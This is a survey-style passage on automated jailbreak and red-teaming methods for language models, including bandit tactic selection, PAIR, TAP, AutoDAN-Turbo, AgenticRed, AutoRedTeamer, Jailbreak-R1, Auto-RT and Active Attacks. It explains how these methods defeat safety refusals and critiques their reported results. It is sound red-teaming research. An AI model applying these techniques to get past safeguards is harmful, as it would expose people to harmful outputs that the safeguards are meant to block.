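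WildTeaming picks a few tactics at random and has a language model use them to rewrite a harmful request. The random choice keeps the attacks varied. On a 2023 version of GPT-4, WildTeaming found at least one working prompt for 80% of requests and PAIR for 79%. The researchers also measured how often each method could find one, two, three, four, and five clearly different working prompts within 30 tries. Averaged over these five goals, WildTeaming succeeded 60% of the time and PAIR 45%. But WildTeaming doesn't use its results to choose tactics, even after a thousand attempts.

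### How one success informs untried combinations

In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues at Capital One (2026) replaced the random choice with a bandit algorithm. They used 13,311 of the tactics and about 50,500 harmful queries that GPT-4 had written for the WildTeaming project. Combining one query with two tactics allows more than 8 trillion combinations, but the main experiments used only one tactic at a time, which leaves about 672 million pairs.

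A run of 10,000 trials covers about one pair in 67,000. A bandit that kept a separate tally for each pair, as in the three-option example, would almost never try the same pair twice, so it would learn almost nothing. The bandit therefore has to estimate an untried pair's chance of success from the results of similar pairs.

The bandit uses text embeddings to measure similarity. An embedding model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with related meanings get similar lists. Zymet and colleagues used a model that produces 768 numbers per sentence and compressed these to 10, so a pair of query and tactic becomes a point with 20 coordinates. If a medical query succeeds with a role-play tactic, the bandit raises its estimate of success for other medical queries with other role-play tactics, including pairs it has never tried. Because it receives the query and the tactic together,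 it can also learn that a tactic works for one topic and fails for another.

In each trial, the program draws 500 random pairs, and a small neural network rates them. The program gives the highest-rated pair to Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, which writes the jailbreak. The target responds, and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, returns 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The program then updates the network's weights to predict these scores better. It also blocks any pair that has succeeded, so the bandit can't get repeated rewards from the same pair.

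The rating of pair $k$ is a random draw,

$$\hat r_k\sim\mathcal N(\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)$$

where $\mu_k$ is the reward the network predicts and $\sigma_k^2$ is larger for pairs unlike those already tried. This method comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Thompson Sampling*, and the normal distribution does the job that the Beta distribution did for three options.

The network has 20 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, which makes $(20+1)\times100+(100+1)=2{,}201$ parameters. It can be this small because the embedding model has already sorted the texts by meaning, so the network only has to learn in which regions of the 20-dimensional space successes occur. A larger network would also be hard to train on 10,000 yes-or-no verdicts. Zymet and colleagues found that a second hidden layer didn't help, and that embeddings of 50 numbers instead of 10 slowed learning. The bandit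 also learned more slowly with embeddings from BERT, an older language model whose training didn't group sentences by meaning.

### The 10,000-trial comparison

Zymet and colleagues ran the bandit and WildTeaming's random choice for 10,000 trials each on three open-weight models. One version of the bandit explored widely, and another concentrated on what had already worked.

| Target | Random choice | Exploring bandit | Concentrating bandit |
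|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

The concentrating bandit more than doubled the success rate of random choice on all three models, and raised it fivefold on Llama-3-70B. The exploring bandit raised it by a factor of 1.35 to 1.8. Even random choice from the list succeeded at least 8.8% of the time, so the list alone made successes frequent enough on these targets for a group-relative update.

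The bandit chose the query as well as the tactic, so it could raise its success rate by choosing queries the target rarely refused. On Llama-3-70B, the concentrating bandit's 4,500 successes came from 1,052 different queries, while random choice's 876 came from 864. Five times as many successes covered only 22% more queries, and they leaned towards medical and health topics. The exploring bandit had far fewer successes but covered 1,321 queries.

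The tactics, by contrast, stayed varied. On Mistral-7B, 500 successes by the concentrating bandit used about 480 different tactics. Zymet and colleagues infer that the targets' safeguards cover particular kinds of query but not necessarily particular kinds of tactic. If so, the bandit probably learned more about which topics a target will discuss than about how to get past a refusal.

Some of what the bandits learned carried over to another model. A concentrating bandit trained on Mistral-7B succeeded 25.4% of the time on Llama-3-70B without further training, nearly three times the random rate. The exploring bandit did better on Llama-3-70B after training on Mistral-7B (18.4%) than when trained on Llama-3-70B itself (15.5%). The 15.5% figure includes early trials, before the bandit had learned anything, so the comparison favours transfer. Still, training on an easy target, where successes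 are more frequent, may give an attacker a useful start on a hard one.

### 150 attempts after 10,000 trials of training

In the HarmBench test, the bandit could not favour easy requests, because the query was fixed for each of 400 behaviours and it chose only the tactic. It found a working jailbreak for 100% of the behaviours on Mistral-7B and 93.4% on Llama-3-70B. AutoDAN-Turbo, an attacker that writes its own strategies, had reached 97.6% and 67.2% respectively, and PAIR had reached 52.5% and 21.5%.

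These percentages are based on up to 150 attempts per behaviour. If all behaviours were equally hard, a success rate of 1.8% per attempt would break 93.4% of them. The HarmBench classifier's false positives also add up over the 150 attempts.

The bandit had also trained for 10,000 trials on the same target before the test, and the 150 attempts don't include those queries. Zymet and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from the AutoDAN-Turbo paper instead of rerunning them, and they give no HarmBench result for random choice. Random pairs succeeded 8.8% of the time on Llama-3-70B in the earlier comparison, so random tactics might also do well with 150 attempts, though that comparison used different requests and a different judge. The test shows that the whole system works on these models, but not how much the bandit contributes.

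### New combinations of known components

The bandit can choose only tactics that are already on the list. The exploring bandit's successful tactics on Llama-3-70B fell into nine families, most often fictional framing (31%), role-play (27%) and obfuscation (22%). These families match the types that WildTeaming had described. Mixtral might produce a new tactic while writing a prompt, but the bandit would attribute the success to the pair of listed tactics, and no part of the system would record the new one.

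h4rm3l is less closed, because its generic primitive accepts any Python function. The synthesiser wrote programs that encode requests in Morse code, Pig Latin and ROT13, a simple letter-shifting cipher, none of which appeared in the starting examples. Doumbouya and colleagues suspect that the Base64 encoding in those examples suggested them. All three schemes are older than language models, so the synthesiser added to its list something that people already knew.

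The combinations can be new and much stronger than the attacks they started from, as the rise from 28% to 74% on Llama-3-8B shows. However, they are often specific to one target. The best program on Llama-3-70B succeeded 90% of the time on that model and 82% on GPT-4o, but only 2% on the smaller Llama-3-8B. Zymet and colleagues point to systems such as AutoDAN-Turbo, which can learn unlisted tactics from scratch.

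## AutoDAN-Turbo: an attacker that keeps written strategies

AutoDAN-Turbo builds its own list of tactics. A language model writes new tactics, and a program stores the ones that helped so that later attacks can use them. AutoDAN-Turbo resembles two earlier attacks, PAIR and TAP, in which a language model revises its own failed prompts, but those attacks keep nothing from one request to the next.

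### PAIR and TAP: revising a prompt

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). An attacking language model writes a prompt, the target responds and a judge gives a verdict. If the attempt fails, the program adds the prompt, the response and the verdict to the attacker's context, and the attacker writes a revised prompt. The target sees only the newest prompt.

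In the July 2024 version of the paper, the verdict is a yes or no, and a yes ends the attack. Every verdict in the attacker's context is therefore a no, so it can learn only from the wording of the responses. It also has few chances to learn within a conversation. Chao and colleagues found that many short conversations worked well, so they ran 30 separate conversations per request with at most three prompts in each. That allows 30 first drafts and 60 revisions, which is closer to repeated sampling from a good prompt writer than to a long search.

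With Llama Guard as judge, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 requests on Vicuna-13B, 48% on GPT-4, 4% on Llama-2-7B and none on Claude 2. Successful attacks on Vicuna took 10 queries on average, while GCG used about 256,000 and succeeded on 56% of requests.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which adds a selection step. In each round, the attacker writes several variations of a prompt, and a second language model, the evaluator, discards the ones it rates as unlikely to work before they reach the target. The target responds to the rest, the evaluator scores the responses, and the highest-scoring prompts become the starting points for the next round. A partial answer can therefore guide the search before any attempt succeeds.

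TAP succeeded on 84% of requests on GPT-4 Turbo, but on only 48% when the attacker wrote a single variation per step. Removing pruning kept the success rate within 12% of the full method's but nearly doubled the number of queries. Mehrotra and colleagues report that on GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with an average of 37.7.

Both attacks start each request with no record of earlier ones. If PAIR needs 40 queries to discover that a target answers requests framed as history questions, it may need another 40 to rediscover this on the next request.

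### How a rise in score becomes a strategy

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a strategy as text that raises the judge's score when the attacker adds it to a prompt. The library of strategies starts empty. In a warm-up stage, the attacker works on 50 requests, using any method, with up to 150 attempts per request. Gemma-1.1-7B, a small open model, scores each response.

The program logs every prompt, response and score. It then draws random pairs of attempts from the log. If one attempt scored higher, a language model called the summariser compares the two prompts and describes what changed. The summariser also receives the existing strategies, so it doesn't describe the same one twice.

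The table shows an invented entry for a harmless case, a target that refuses to reveal the endings of detective novels.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Retrieval key | Embedding of the first response, a refusal on the grounds that endings should surprise the reader |
| First prompt | Asks who the murderer is |
| Later prompt | Explains that a reading group has finished the book and wants to discuss the murderer's motive |
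| Rise in score | 4 points, from 2 to 6 |
| Name | Finished-reader framing |
| Definition | State that the audience already knows the ending, so that there is nothing left to spoil |

Neither attempt reaches 8.5, the score at which AutoDAN-Turbo stops, but the pair still produces a library entry. The attacker can therefore learn before its first success. GCG can too, but it learns from the loss, which requires access to the target's weights, and AutoDAN-Turbo doesn't need that access. If every response is a refusal with the same score, however, no pair shows a rise and the library stays empty.

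In the next stage, AutoDAN-Turbo goes through the 400 HarmBench requests five times, using the library and adding to it. The first attempt at each request uses no strategy, because there is no response to search with yet. After that, the program embeds the target's latest response, finds the entries with the most similar keys and ranks them by their rise in score. If the best rise is above 5 points, the attacker must use that strategy. If it is between 2 and 5, the attacker receives all the strategies in that range and may combine them. If it is below 2, the program instructs the attacker to avoid the retrieved strategies and try a different one.

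Suppose the target later refuses to reveal the ending of a film, again because endings should surprise people. This refusal resembles the stored one, so the program retrieves the finished-reader framing. A strategy found on one topic can therefore be reused on another when the target gives the same reason for refusing. But if the target refuses every request with the same sentence, the keys are nearly identical and the ranking depends almost entirely on the rise in score. Each rise comes from a single pair of attempts scored by a small model, so some top-ranked strategies were probably just lucky.

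AutoDAN-Turbo never changes the attacker's weights. Everything it learns is text, which a person can read, edit, or give to a different attacker. Red-TTT instead stores what it learns in the attacker's weights.

### Success rates on the models of 2023 and 2024

The finished library held 73 strategies when Gemma-7B was the attacker and summariser, and 56 when Llama-3-70B filled both roles. Liu and colleagues then froze the library and ran the attack on the HarmBench requests again, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge. The table gives results for the Llama-3-70B attacker.

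| Target | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.8% | 8.3% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 21.5% | 24.4% | 67.2% |
| Gemini Pro | 43.0% | 57.4% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.6% | 35.8% | 88.5% |
| Average of eight targets | 22.8% | 26.0% | 57.7% |

The strategy library helped least on Claude 2.1, where attacks succeeded least often. With Gemma-7B as the attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 1.6% of requests, compared with 2.8% for PAIR.

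The average StrongREJECT score was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if every failed attack scored 0, the successes would average about 0.43, so many of the responses that HarmBench's classifier marked as successful were probably vague or incomplete.

With the library in place, a successful attack by the Gemma-7B version took 6.7 queries on average, against 52.6 for PAIR. These averages exclude failed attacks and the queries spent on building the library. During the library-building stage, the success rate on Llama-3-70B rose from 11.3% at 10 queries per request to 46.0% at 25 and 63.8% at 125. TAP's rate was 24.4% at both 25 and 125 queries.

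That plateau is suspicious, because further tries normally succeed on a few more requests. Liu and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero throughout, which removes the randomness from their outputs. If they ran PAIR and TAP this way, restarting an attack on a request would mostly produce the same prompts. Chao and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for PAIR's attacker to keep its prompts varied. The comparison may therefore understate what the attacks without a library could do with more queries.

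The main test also used the 400 requests from which AutoDAN-Turbo had built its library. Each library entry includes an example prompt, so the attacker could retrieve one that had already worked on the same request. This overlap may have had little effect, because the success rate fell by less than 4% on requests from other collections.

To test transfer between models, Liu and colleagues built a library of 21 strategies by running AutoDAN-Turbo with Llama-2-7B, then froze it and changed the attacker and the target. With Llama-2-7B still as attacker, the success rate was 27.5% on Llama-2-7B, 41.3% on Llama-3-70B and 48.0% on Gemini Pro. With Llama-3-70B as attacker and the same strategies, the rates were 33.4%, 58.8% and 64.4%. The strategies work on models they were not developed on, but the stronger attacker succeeded more often with them on all three targets. A run with the same attackers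 and an empty library would show how much the strategies contribute.

### Discovery or recall

Liu and colleagues' claim that AutoDAN-Turbo finds strategies "from scratch" is true only of its strategy library, which starts empty. The attacker is a language model, and the text such models learn from includes forum posts and papers about jailbreaks, as well as a great deal of writing about persuasion. If the attacker produces a role-play prompt on its first attempt, it may be repeating something people have described many times.

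Liu and colleagues give an example of a strategy that combines an expert's endorsement with testimonials from ordinary users. PAIR's instructions already included appeals to authority as one of three approaches. The combination may be new, but both parts are familiar from advertising. AutoDAN-Turbo's instructions to the attacker also call for "unique persuasion methods", which steers it towards this kind of strategy.

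The transfer test provides some indirect evidence that the library mostly reflects what the attacker already knows. When Liu and colleagues let the library grow, it stayed at 21 strategies on all seven targets with Llama-2-7B as the attacker, but reached between 23 and 35 with other attackers. This would also happen if Llama-2-7B were too weak to invent new strategies.

Another experiment added seven human strategies, published in 2023 and 2024, after the search had gone 3,000 attempts without finding a new one. They included ciphers and pictures made of text characters. The success rate rose from 36.6% to 40.8% on Llama-2-7B with the Gemma-7B attacker, and from 88.5% to 93.4% on GPT-4 Turbo with the Llama-3-70B attacker. So the search had missed useful techniques that people had already found. The attackers' training data may not have covered these techniques, or the attackers may have been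 too weak to carry them out.

After the injection, the libraries grew by 12 to 14 entries, five to seven more than the researchers had added. AutoDAN-Turbo evidently derives new strategies from the ones it receives, but these are still variations on known strategies.

Several experiments could separate discovery from recall:

- Researchers could ask the attacker to list every jailbreak strategy it knows before it contacts a target. Anything on that list is recall, although a model may fail to list things it would use in practice.
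- They could shuffle the scores among the attempts before the summariser sees them. If the resulting library is equally good, the target's responses had little to do with what went into it.
- They could use an attacker whose training data ends before anyone described a certain technique, and see whether it finds that technique.
- They could train a target to refuse except under some arbitrary condition that no text has ever described, such as a request written as a weather report. An attacker that finds this condition can't have read about it.

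The last experiment would give the most convincing evidence of search, though an attacker could find a planted weakness and still be unable to invent techniques that work on ordinary models. The main experiments on AutoDAN-Turbo make none of these comparisons, so the attacker may only be recalling known techniques and learning when to use them. Such an attacker is still useful to a red team, but developers could prepare for most of its attacks by training against published techniques. That training wouldn't be enough against an attacker that invents new ones.

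### AgenticRed: evolving the whole attacking system

AutoDAN-Turbo's loop is hand-designed, including the warm-up, the summariser and the rules for retrieval. *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) has a language model design the loop instead. GPT-5, as the "meta agent", writes programs that control how an attacker drafts its prompts, uses the feedback and tries again. Claudini's coding agents did something similar for token search.

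The meta agent starts from an archive of two systems with their success rates. One is Self-Refine, a general method in which a model criticises and revises its own output. The other scores attempts using the judge's confidence in its verdict, so two failed attempts can receive different scores. In each generation, the meta agent writes several new systems, and the program tests them on a small set of requests. The best one goes through a full evaluation and joins the archive, where the meta agent can build on it. A memory of failed prompts helps later systems avoid repeating them.

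On HarmBench, the best evolved systems succeeded on 96% of requests on Llama-2-7B, 98% on Llama-3-8B and 100% on Qwen3-8B, after six, four and two generations of search. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 36%, 62% and 83% respectively.

These systems run HarmBench's classifier during the attack and stop as soon as it labels a response a success, so they optimise the same measure that is used for the final figure. Yuan and colleagues had five people check 200 responses. Of the responses that most of the five rejected, the classifier had labelled a quarter as successes. Under StrongREJECT, which was not used during the evolution, the score on Llama-2-7B was 0.58, well below what one would expect from the 96% figure but nearly five times AutoDAN-Turbo's 0.12.

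Without further adjustment, the evolved systems succeeded on 100% of requests on GPT-5.1, 88% on GPT-5.2 and 48% on Claude Haiku 4.5, though the text gives 44% for Haiku. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Yuan and colleagues copied the other attacks' results from another paper, and some look odd. For example, AutoDAN-Turbo has a 0.5% success rate on DeepSeek-R1, while the much simpler PAIR has 82.5%. Either AutoDAN-Turbo's strategies have become less effective or the other paper tested it under poor conditions, so it is unclear how large AgenticRed's lead is on commercial models.

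Yuan and colleagues describe the evolved strategies as emergent because the meta agent did more than recombine the systems in its archive, but they also trace the strategies to GPT-5's knowledge of the research literature. Over ten generations of the run against Llama-2-7B, the meta agent repeatedly used three published techniques. It used attack templates ten times, genetic operators (which splice and mutate prompts) ten times, and refusal suppression (which rejects responses containing stock refusal phrases) eight times. Yuan and colleagues call this mode collapse and say it prevents the discovery of novel attacks.

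The search also depended heavily on its starting point. When Yuan and colleagues removed the system with the graded signal from the archive, the meta agent made no progress after the second generation. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 as the meta agent, the search never matched the best results.

### AutoRedTeamer: adding attacks from new papers

A pretrained attacker can recall only what was public before its training ended. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by looking up newer research. One agent searches an academic database for jailbreak papers from the past year and rates them for novelty and reported success. It then proposes attacks that need only black-box access, some taken directly from the papers and some combining their ideas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes each attack as a short Python program. If the program succeeds on less than 30% of a small set of HarmBench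 requests, the agent revises it.

A separate agent carries out the attacks. It records how often each attack and each combination succeeds, looks up similar earlier requests and chooses what to try next. This record serves the same purpose as the bandit's estimates, but a language model makes the choice. The library began with four human-designed attacks, including PAIR, and the system added eight.

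Zhou and colleagues tested AutoRedTeamer on 240 HarmBench requests, with GPT-4o as judge. The numbers in brackets are average model calls per request.

| Target | AutoDAN-Turbo | AutoRedTeamer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67% (8) | 82% (14) |
| GPT-4o | 76% (6) | 69% (16) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 96% (3) | 96% (9) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% (258) | 28% (12) |

Preparation took 82 calls for AutoRedTeamer and about 60,000 for AutoDAN-Turbo. The 60,000 calls average 150 per request over HarmBench's 400 requests, but only 6 if an attacker reuses the library on 10,000 requests. The 82 calls also exclude the trial and error of the researchers who developed the published attacks AutoRedTeamer mostly uses, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo's total includes its own.

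On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a prompt written by a human expert succeeded on 14% of requests by itself. It was one of the four attacks in AutoRedTeamer's starting library, so it may account for a good part of the 28%.

AutoRedTeamer can also write its own test requests from the name of a risk category. Its requests succeeded 90% of the time on Llama-3-8B, compared with 21% for a fixed set written by people. But it replaces requests that keep failing, so the final set is biased towards requests the target will answer, as the bandit's choices were.

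Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of the library on Llama-3.1-70B to measure the value of the added attacks. The full library succeeded on 82% of requests (the paper's text gives 86%), the eight added attacks alone on 78%, and the four original ones alone on 75%. With 240 requests, a gap of a few points could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues take the 78% as evidence that the agent can discover effective strategies independently, but the eight include published techniques, such as putting the request in the past tense, as well as attacks they call novel, based on logic puzzles and obscure cultural references. Testing discovery would require running the novel attacks without the published ones.

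## Jailbreak-R1 and Auto-RT: reinforcement learning with added rewards

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo and AutoRedTeamer store what they learn as text or code. In an early example, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained one language model to write prompts for another, with a reward from a classifier that rated the target's responses. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) write in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that the attacker tends to overfit to the reward and repeat nearly the same successful prompt.

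This narrowing is called mode collapse, and it happens after the attacker has found something that works. On a hard request, the attacker may find nothing that works. Later methods add rewards to address both problems. Novelty rewards encourage prompts unlike earlier ones, and reward shaping gives credit for partial progress towards a success.

### Mode collapse and the novelty reward

This example again uses a target that refuses to reveal the endings of detective novels. The attacker has four kinds of prompt and at first uses each a quarter of the time. In a simplified model of training, each update multiplies each kind's share by $e^{s}$, where $s$ is that kind's success rate, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The success rates in the table are invented.

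| Kind of prompt | Success rate | Share after 50 updates | Share with a small novelty reward | Share with a larger one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the readers have finished the book | 30% | 99.3% | 53% | 40% |
| Asks for an essay on the murderer's motive | 20% | 0.7% | 33% | 30% |
| Asks in French | 10% | under 0.01% | 13% | 20% |
| Asks in capital letters | 0% | under 0.01% | 0% | 10% |
| Average success rate | | 29.9% | 24% | 20% |

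The essay prompt works two-thirds as often as the best prompt, but after 50 updates the attacker rarely writes it. A red team reading the attacker's output would find one weakness and miss two others.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, added a reward for novelty. A simple version compares the embedding $\phi(x)$ of a new prompt with those of the earlier prompts $H$:

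$$R(x)=S(x)+\lambda\Big(1-\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x'\in H}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big)\Big)$$

$S(x)$ is the judge's score and $\lambda$ is the weight on novelty. In the table, prompts of the same kind count as identical and prompts of different kinds as unrelated, so the novelty bonus for a kind shrinks as the attacker uses it more. The attacker's shares of attempts settle where every kind still in use earns the same total reward. With $\lambda=0.5$, the attacker keeps using all three working kinds. With $\lambda=1$, it also uses capital letters in a tenth of its attempts, even though they never work, because the novelty bonus makes up for the missing successes.

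A prompt can use new wording without taking a new approach. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found in *Active Attacks* that attackers whose prompts were, on average, far apart in embedding space still concentrated on a few categories of harm. The three example prompts from one such attacker all asked how to find somebody's home or current location.

### Goals first, attacks second

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI assigned goals to the attacker instead of letting it choose them. A language model first writes a long list of goals, or extracts them from human red-teaming attempts, and creates a test for each one. For example, one harmless goal is to make an assistant persuade the user to exercise daily, and its test is whether the response urges daily exercise. The attacker writes a prompt for its assigned goal. Another language model then applies the test to the target's response, and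 the probability it assigns to "yes" becomes the reward.

Zymet and colleagues' bandit could raise its success rate by shifting towards medical questions, but an attacker that must work on whatever goal it is given can't do this. Separate tests also let Beutel and colleagues train an attacker for prompt injection, where no general classifier could recognise every behaviour a hidden instruction might specify.

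The attacker still relied on a small set of tactics across many goals, even though it scored well on the usual diversity measures. Beutel and colleagues therefore had it make several attempts in a row, with the earlier ones in its context, and rewarded it for succeeding in a different style each time. They report that the resulting attacks were highly effective and considerably more diverse than those from earlier general methods.

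### Jailbreak-R1: three stages of training

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Jailbreak-R1* that an untrained attacker has too little knowledge of jailbreaks, collapses too easily and succeeds too rarely. They train the attacker in three stages.

The first stage is imitation, for which the researchers selected about 2,000 varied prompts from the WildTeaming collection. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, used each prompt as an example to write a short plan followed by an attack. The researchers then fine-tuned the same model on these plans and attacks. Without this fine-tuning, telling the model to think before writing didn't improve its attacks.

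The second stage uses 1,000 harmful requests and no target at all. The attacker writes a group of six prompts for a request and receives

$$R_{\text{warm}}=R_{\text{consis}}+R_{\text{div}}$$

The consistency reward $R_{\text{consis}}$ is 1 if a small classifier finds that the prompt still makes the original request, and 0 otherwise. Without it, the attacker could earn the diversity reward by changing the subject. The diversity reward $R_{\text{div}}$ ranks the consistent prompts in the group by how much each differs from the others in wording and meaning, from 0 for the most typical prompt to 1 for the most unusual.

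If all six prompts are consistent, their total rewards vary between 1 and 2. The group-relative update can therefore always use differences in reward, even on a request where the target would refuse every prompt. But these differences reflect originality, so the attacker does not yet learn what gets past the target.

The target enters in the third stage, which uses 5,000 requests. Guo and colleagues first weakened it by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. Three passes over these data gave the weakest version, two passes a stronger one and a single pass the strongest. The attacker trains against the weakest version first and the strongest last, an idea that *Curriculum of Models* later developed into a full training scheme. The reward is now

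$$R_{\text{train}}=\begin{cases}1+R_{\text{div}} & \text{if the judge accepts the response}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

so an unusual prompt that fails no longer earns anything.

### What each stage contributed

Guo and colleagues tested the attacker on HarmBench, with up to five attempts per request. Jailbreak-R1-Zero is a version that skipped the imitation stage.

| Target | AutoDAN-Turbo | Jailbreak-R1-Zero | Jailbreak-R1 |
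|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 53.5% | 62.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 25.0% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.5% | 53.0% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.5% | 42.0% | 58.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 88.5% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Average of eight targets | 52.3% | 55.9% | 65.2% |

The commercial models tested are several generations old, so the success rates against them will matter less over time than the comparison between Jailbreak-R1 with and without imitation of known jailbreaks. Imitation added about nine percentage points to the average success rate and made the prompts more diverse. Reinforcement learning without imitation still did slightly better than AutoDAN-Turbo, but much of the full system's lead came from imitating prompts that ordinary users had already written.

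The training requests probably overlap with the test requests. Guo and colleagues list 397 of HarmBench's 510 requests among those they collected for training. Unless they later removed the test requests, the attacker was trained on many of the requests used to test it.

Jailbreak-R1's diversity scores are close to the maximum, between 0.96 and 0.99, compared with 0.90 to 0.93 for AutoDAN-Turbo. However, the score measures how much prompts differ in wording and meaning, which the training rewarded directly. It doesn't show whether the attacker uses many tactics or rewords a few.

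To test whether the weakened targets helped, the researchers also trained the attacker directly against the original target. Its reward fluctuated without rising steadily, as expected when most groups contain no success. Against the weakened versions, the reward rose. Part of that difference is because the same attacker gets more reward against a weaker target even if it learns nothing. But the reward kept rising as the targets became harder, which suggests that the attacker was learning.

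The second stage helped less. It reduced the number of attempts per success and made the final prompts slightly more diverse, but it didn't significantly raise the success rate. Additional training against Llama-2-7B raised the success rate on that model by 3.8% but lowered it on Llama-3-8B by 4.3%, so some of what the attacker learns is specific to one target. Guo and colleagues also concede that safety classifiers easily detect the attacker's prompts, and that the attacker can't adjust a prompt after reading the response.

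### Auto-RT: pruning and a weakened target

*Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker model to write strategies instead of finished prompts. A strategy is a short instruction for rephrasing, such as "use synonyms". A second model applies it to a harmful request, the target responds, and a safety classifier judges the response. Because the strategy is separate from the request, Auto-RT can try it on many requests.

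Auto-RT changes ordinary reinforcement learning in two ways. It prunes highly redundant strategies early so that more queries go to promising ones, and it uses a weakened copy of the target to supply a smoother reward. If the target refuses a prompt but the weakened copy answers it, the attacker gets some credit, so two failed strategies can receive different rewards. Where researchers can't fine-tune the target, they can weaken it by putting examples of harmful answers into its context.

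The copy must be weak enough for jailbreaks to succeed fairly often, but it must still behave like the target. A little fine-tuning on harmful data weakens a model's refusals in a consistent way, so a prompt that breaks the copy is probably closer to breaking the target. Too much fine-tuning damages the model and makes its refusals inconsistent, so success on the copy is then little evidence of progress against the target.

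The First Inverse Rate measures this inconsistency. As the model gets weaker, the rate changes little at first and then jumps. Auto-RT uses the last copy before the jump. In tests with six targets and six increasingly weak copies of each, attacks did best with that copy.

According to the ICLR 2026 abstract, success rates improve by "up to 16.63%" over existing methods. In 2025 results on 16 open models, 16.63 percentage points is the average gain over plain reinforcement learning (38.38% against 21.75%). The largest gain was 42 points, from 6.15% to 48.15% on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The gain was under half a point on Llama 3 8B, and there was none on Gemma 2 9B.

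Plain reinforcement learning was also a weak baseline. Fine-tuning the attacker on strategies that had already worked, a simpler method than Auto-RT, averaged 23.3%, about 15 points below Auto-RT. On R2D2, a model trained to resist attacks, Auto-RT succeeded 12.5% of the time, compared with 27.2% for sampling strategies from an attacker with examples in its context.

The next table shows the results averaged over the 16 models. In the second round, the researchers defended each target against the first-round strategies and then attacked it again. Similarity has a maximum of 1, and lower values mean more varied strategies.

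| Version | First round | Similarity of strategies | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 21.8% | 0.57 | 16.0% |
| With pruning | 24.7% | 0.52 | 38.3% |
| With the weakened copy | 29.2% | 0.61 | 38.3% |
| With both (Auto-RT) | 38.4% | 0.52 | 38.2% |

Together, the two additions gained 16.6 points in the first round, more than the sum of the 2.9 and 7.4 points they gained separately. The weakened copy alone made the strategies more alike, possibly because a smoother reward also leads the attacker to settle on one strategy sooner. Pruning more than offset this effect.

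The second-round results are weak evidence that Auto-RT keeps finding new strategies after a defence. AutoDAN, an older attack that evolves human-written jailbreaks, succeeded more often than Auto-RT in the first round, at 55.2%, but fell to 17.9% in the second. Strangely, though, attacks using pruning alone succeeded far more often on defended targets than on undefended ones, and Auto-RT's own success rate on R2D2 rose from 12.5% to 41.8%. Either the defence damaged the targets or the second search had some advantage over the first.

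### Active Attacks: closing off what already works

Active Attacks counters mode collapse by changing the target in the other direction, making it harder to jailbreak. After the attacker has trained for a while, the program collects the prompts that produced harmful responses, fine-tunes the target to refuse them, resets the attacker to its original weights and starts again. Prompts that worked in the first round now earn little reward, so the attacker has to find different ones. GPT-Red goes further and trains a defender alongside the attacker.

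Yun and colleagues combined this with a GFlowNet, a training method that aims to sample prompts in proportion to a weight instead of maximising the reward:

$$p(x)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability of the prompt under the original language model, which favours natural text, and $r(x)$ is the average probability of harm that a classifier assigns to the responses. With $\beta=0.1$, a prompt with a reward of 1.0 has only 2.7 times the weight of an equally natural one with a reward of 0.9, so the attacker should produce both. In practice, the attacker can only produce prompts it has found, and it explores little once it has good ones. Refusal training makes those prompts ineffective, which forces the attacker to explore.

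Prompt variety grew for about five rounds and then levelled off. On a target with 1.5 billion parameters, the additional fine-tuning took 1 hour 18 minutes, which added about 6% to the 22 hours 34 minutes of attacker training.

The ICML 2026 abstract of *Active Attacks* reports an improvement in success rate from 0.07% to 31.28%, "more than 400×". The two figures come from different copies of the target. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on prompts from the ordinary GFlowNet and the other on prompts from Active Attacks, then attacked each copy with the other method's prompts. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time and the GFlowNet 0.07%. The ratio is so large mainly because the GFlowNet's rate is almost zero. The prompts from Active Attacks covered nearly everything the GFlowNet had found, while the GFlowNet's prompts missed about a third of what Active Attacks found.

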